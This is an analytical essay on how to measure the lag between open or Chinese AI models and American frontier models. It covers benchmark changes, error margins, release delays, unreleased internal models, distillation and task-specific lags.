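A fair comparison of lags over time needs the same two sides, tests and rule for a match throughout. *How far behind are open models?* keeps the sides and the rule constant but changes the tests. It includes MMLU mainly to cover the early years, while data from harder tests such as ARC-AGI-2 come later. Part of the lag's growth since January 2025 could therefore come from the change of tests, although the lag grew on both public and private tests.

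The drawback of keeping the tests constant is that no single test can distinguish among the models of 2023 and also among those of 2026. SemiAnalysis uses different benchmarks for each era and sets the best result in each era to 100. This keeps scores from bunching at the top or bottom, but a change in the lag between eras may come from the new benchmarks. A scale like the ECI is a better compromise, as long as all the lags come from one version of the scores.

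The trend in the lag also needs a margin of error. For its estimates of progress on the ECI, Epoch AI refitted the trend line to 500 resampled sets of scores and reported the range of slopes. Analysts could do the same for the lag by recalculating every lag in each set and fitting a line to the results. That would account for errors in the scores, but not for chance differences in which models came out and when.

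This second source of error can be large. Suppose a follower sets eight records at regular intervals over 18 months, and the lags at release typically fall about two months above or below a straight line. The standard error of the slope is then 1.4 months a year, and the 95% interval extends about 3.5 months a year on either side of the estimate, so a lag that seems to grow by two months a year could be shrinking.

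Using daily lags instead would give about 550 data points, but the same few releases would determine almost all of them. A standard regression would treat the points as independent, so its margin of error would be far too small.

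## Whether matched scores show how far ahead a developer is

An analyst who got the scores, dates and matching rule right would still know only when two developers' released models reached the same score. Most readers want to know how far ahead the leader is. To get from "the follower matched the leader's score after six months" to "the follower is six months behind", they have to accept four premises:

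1. Models with equal scores have equal ability.
2. Release dates show when each developer had that ability.
3. The follower will need about six months to reach the leader's present level.
4. The lag belongs to the developer and not only to the task.

### Equal scores and real work

Two models can score the same on tests and still differ in how well they do real work. SemiAnalysis accepts that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on its composite of agent benchmarks, but its staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better software around its model, and because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work, especially public ones that developers can train for. Only the second reason casts doubt on whether equal scores mean equal ability, because better software does not make the model itself more able. The same composite ranked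 GPT-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.5, although users had a better experience with Opus 4.5. Both models came from leading American developers, so scores can mislead for leaders as well as followers.

Harder tests can also separate models that had similar scores on easier ones. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions to its Intelligence Index. On the old version, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world, three points behind the leader. On the new one, it ranks 12th with 47 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new tests may expose weaknesses that the old ones missed. That is plausible, but part of the drop is due to Fable 5.2 coming out after the change. It would be fairer to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models that were already out in October.

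Usage is evidence from outside benchmarks, but it reflects price as well as ability. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that many of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, are Chinese, but that most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article from the investment firm Sequoia, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. That count excludes closed models, so it shows Qwen displacing other open models but doesn't measure the gap between open and closed ones.

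A field trial could separate a model's ability from the effects of price and habit. Its organisers would randomly give each worker one of two models with the same score, hide the models' names, run both in the same software and compare the finished work.

Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost, and the follower's model is often cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. But these figures use advertised prices, which depend on each company's profit margin and don't show how much hardware a model needs.

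scaling01 suspects that the followers need more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor suggests that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have around 1.5 trillion. Kimi K3 also reasons less efficiently, according to scaling01. If so, the same chips could run fewer copies of Kimi K3, and equal scores would understate the American lead. Total size is only a rough guide to running costs, though, because many models use a small part of their parameters for each word.

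Different benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order, so a follower that matches a leader on a wide range of tests has probably come close in ability. Matching the leader on only a few popular tests is much weaker evidence of similar ability.

### Release dates and held-back models

Developers finish models before they release them. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores on his timeline earlier with private models. If the leader holds a finished model back for h_L months and the follower holds its own back for h_F months, then:

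lag in ability = lag between releases + h_L − h_F

The delay between training and release can be long. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after finishing its training, according to SemiAnalysis. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 16.3 months after GPT-4's release. Measured between the ends of the two models' training, the lag is 23.5 months minus however long Meta held Llama back. More recently, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. SemiAnalysis assumes that its training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released the related Fable 5 to the public.

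The usual reply is that followers hold models back too, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so only the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's matters. scaling01 thinks American labs' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to China's lag. Many choices of benchmark or matching rule change the estimate by more than that.

But this reply assumes that leaders eventually release their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The article gives no scores, so nobody can convert the claim into months. Some of the evidence is public, however, since a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased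 version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, doubted that insiders were seeing anything specific that should cause much more alarm than the public evidence. The interview took place in September, before the Riemann proof.

If leaders stopped releasing models, time-to-match would badly understate how far behind followers are. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader releases nothing after January. By July the follower has matched the leader's best public model. The daily procedure then gives a lag of zero, although the follower is still six months behind the models the leader uses internally.

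scaling01 suspected that something similar explained why Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier in July 2026. In this view, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. Both companies did release stronger models in September. By October the best open model was 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index, until Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap to three, as 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports. This fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the September models may not have been ready in July.

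For some purposes, only released models matter. A company can't buy an unreleased model, and a criminal can't use one without stealing it. But the developer can use an unreleased model to speed up AI research, so the model may affect who leads next.

### Whether the follower will need as long again

Forecasters need the forward-looking lag, which can be much longer than the backward-looking lag that analysts publish. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind but expected Chinese models to take 11 months to match Mythos Preview.

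AISI likewise warned that open models might not repeat the jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April. But by 21 August, four and a half months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, SemiAnalysis was already writing about GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, can do advanced hacking work without human help. Barry's measure, which compares scores, still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

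Following is probably easier than leading. The leader has shown that a method works, so followers waste less effort on ideas that fail. Methods also spread through publications, conversations and researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

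SemiAnalysis argues that followers are catching up faster, with the lag halving in each new era. By its count, open models took 8.5 months to match the first leading reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the first leading model for agentic work. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three eras, and it depends on which model the count starts from. If it starts from GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5, the latest lag is six months.

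Copying also has limits. Even a follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release would need about three months for a new training run, by Epoch AI's illustrative figure. MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models, and leaders have far more computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

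### What distillation contributes

Followers' most disputed advantage is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. There is little doubt that it happens. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. Reuters found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

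American developers distil Chinese models too. Sequoia reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. China's commerce ministry says many American companies have done the same, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

It is much less clear how many months distillation saves. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its view needs independent support. It published counts of the exchanges it had traced to three of them, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines:

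| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

Interconnects considers DeepSeek's use too small to matter. It estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an American open model. That much text could improve a model noticeably, but training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse. Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a time gap. The number of exchanges also doesn't closely track model performance. MiniMax made almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot set records among open models in 2026. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic may have missed some accounts and could not count the use of other companies'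 models.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad ability with several times less computing power. That probably wouldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, partly because much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled text as mainly a starting point for that stage. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

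The question is hard to settle for Moonshot's models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused the company of distilling American models to make Kimi K3, researchers replied that the evidence was lacking. 佘 offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the view that Chinese progress depends on distillation, because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so it would have kept anything Kimi K3 had learned from American models. Outsiders also don't know how well the new defences worked.

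How much followers rely on distillation matters for forecasts of the lag. If distillation saves them a lot of time, leaders could lengthen the lag by keeping their best models private. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. If followers mostly rely on their own research, a crackdown on distillation would have little effect.

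### The developer or the task

A developer's lag can differ so much between tasks that no single number describes it. Kimi K3 led a ranking for building web pages while trailing a seven-month-old model in advanced mathematics. Some of this variation is systematic, because leaders tend to develop new abilities first and followers then catch up, so lags should be longest on the newest abilities. Lambert says open models are in perpetual catch-up because closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks.

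In April 2026 a White House memorandum raised a related objection, that distilled models only appear to match the originals, and only on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

Figures in Epoch AI's article allow a small check on whether distillation helps with some tests much more than others. They compare DeepSeek's R1 with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows how many times higher R1's odds of success were:

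| Test | R1 | Distilled model | Score gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points | 2.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 49.1% | 22.4 points | 2.6 |
| AIME | 79.8% | 55.5% | 24.3 points | 3.2 |

The distilled model scores almost as many points as R1 on MATH and far fewer on the other two tests. When the scores are converted to odds, though, it is about equally far behind on all three, so the near match on MATH comes from the ceiling on scores. But step-by-step reasoning helps on all three tests, and Epoch AI notes that distilled models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

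Developers in the same country may also lag for different reasons. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent Chinese labs distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. If so, cutting off access to American models should lengthen Moonshot's lag more than Alibaba's, and a single figure for China would hide the difference.

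The best defence of the fourth premise is that developers rank in a similar order on different tests, so an average over many tests gives some information about the developer. But that average is a poor guide to how the developer will do on any one task, particularly a new one.

### Which lag suits which use

People who ask how far behind a developer is may need quite different dates and standards:

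| Use | Start of the clock | End of the clock | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing defences | Defenders get access to the leader's model | The follower's weights become public | The same dangerous ability, even with a lower score |
| Choosing a model to buy | A closed model can first do the buyer's work | A cheaper model can do it | Good enough results on the buyer's own tasks |
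| Judging a country's lead | The leader has a working model internally | The follower has one internally | Similar ability in many fields, and the hardware to use it widely |

AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. That time depends on when their access begins. If GLM-5.3's weights were public by 21 August 2026, defenders who could use Mythos Preview from 7 April had at most four and a half months before an open model could also hack without human help. Those who had to wait for Fable 5 in June had less than two and a half months.

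For a buyer, the lag on a task ends once a cheaper model does it well enough, however far ahead the best models are. Price may then matter more than any remaining difference in scores. Lambert notes that many users set up an open model once and never replace it if it performs adequately. Others still pay for the most capable model because their work is at the limit of what AI can do.

A country's strategic lead depends on much more than its best model. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that even if Chinese models match American ones, the United States will keep an advantage because it owns far more chips, and more advanced ones, which let it run more copies of a model and use AI more widely in its economy. China may have its own advantage in putting AI to use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy is to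 accept a lag of one to two years in models while it catches up in chip production and concentrates on applications.

A lead of a few months would matter most if some level of AI gave its first owner a permanent advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects that idea and argues that competitors would copy any such system. It points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But four years is far longer than any current estimate of the lag between American and Chinese models, and a leader whose AI speeds up its own research might extend even a short lead.

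Governments that want to slow AI development for safety reasons need another figure. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They distinguish capabilities that China develops itself from those it gets from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. If a follower is m months behind and a share s of its progress depends on the leader's continued help, then after the leader stops and that help ends, the follower will need this long to draw level:

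m / (1 − s)

A follower that is six months behind and depends on the leader for half of its progress would need 12 months to match the leader's current models without that help. If the leader paused development but did not restrict access, the follower could keep distilling those models and would match them in between six and 12 months.
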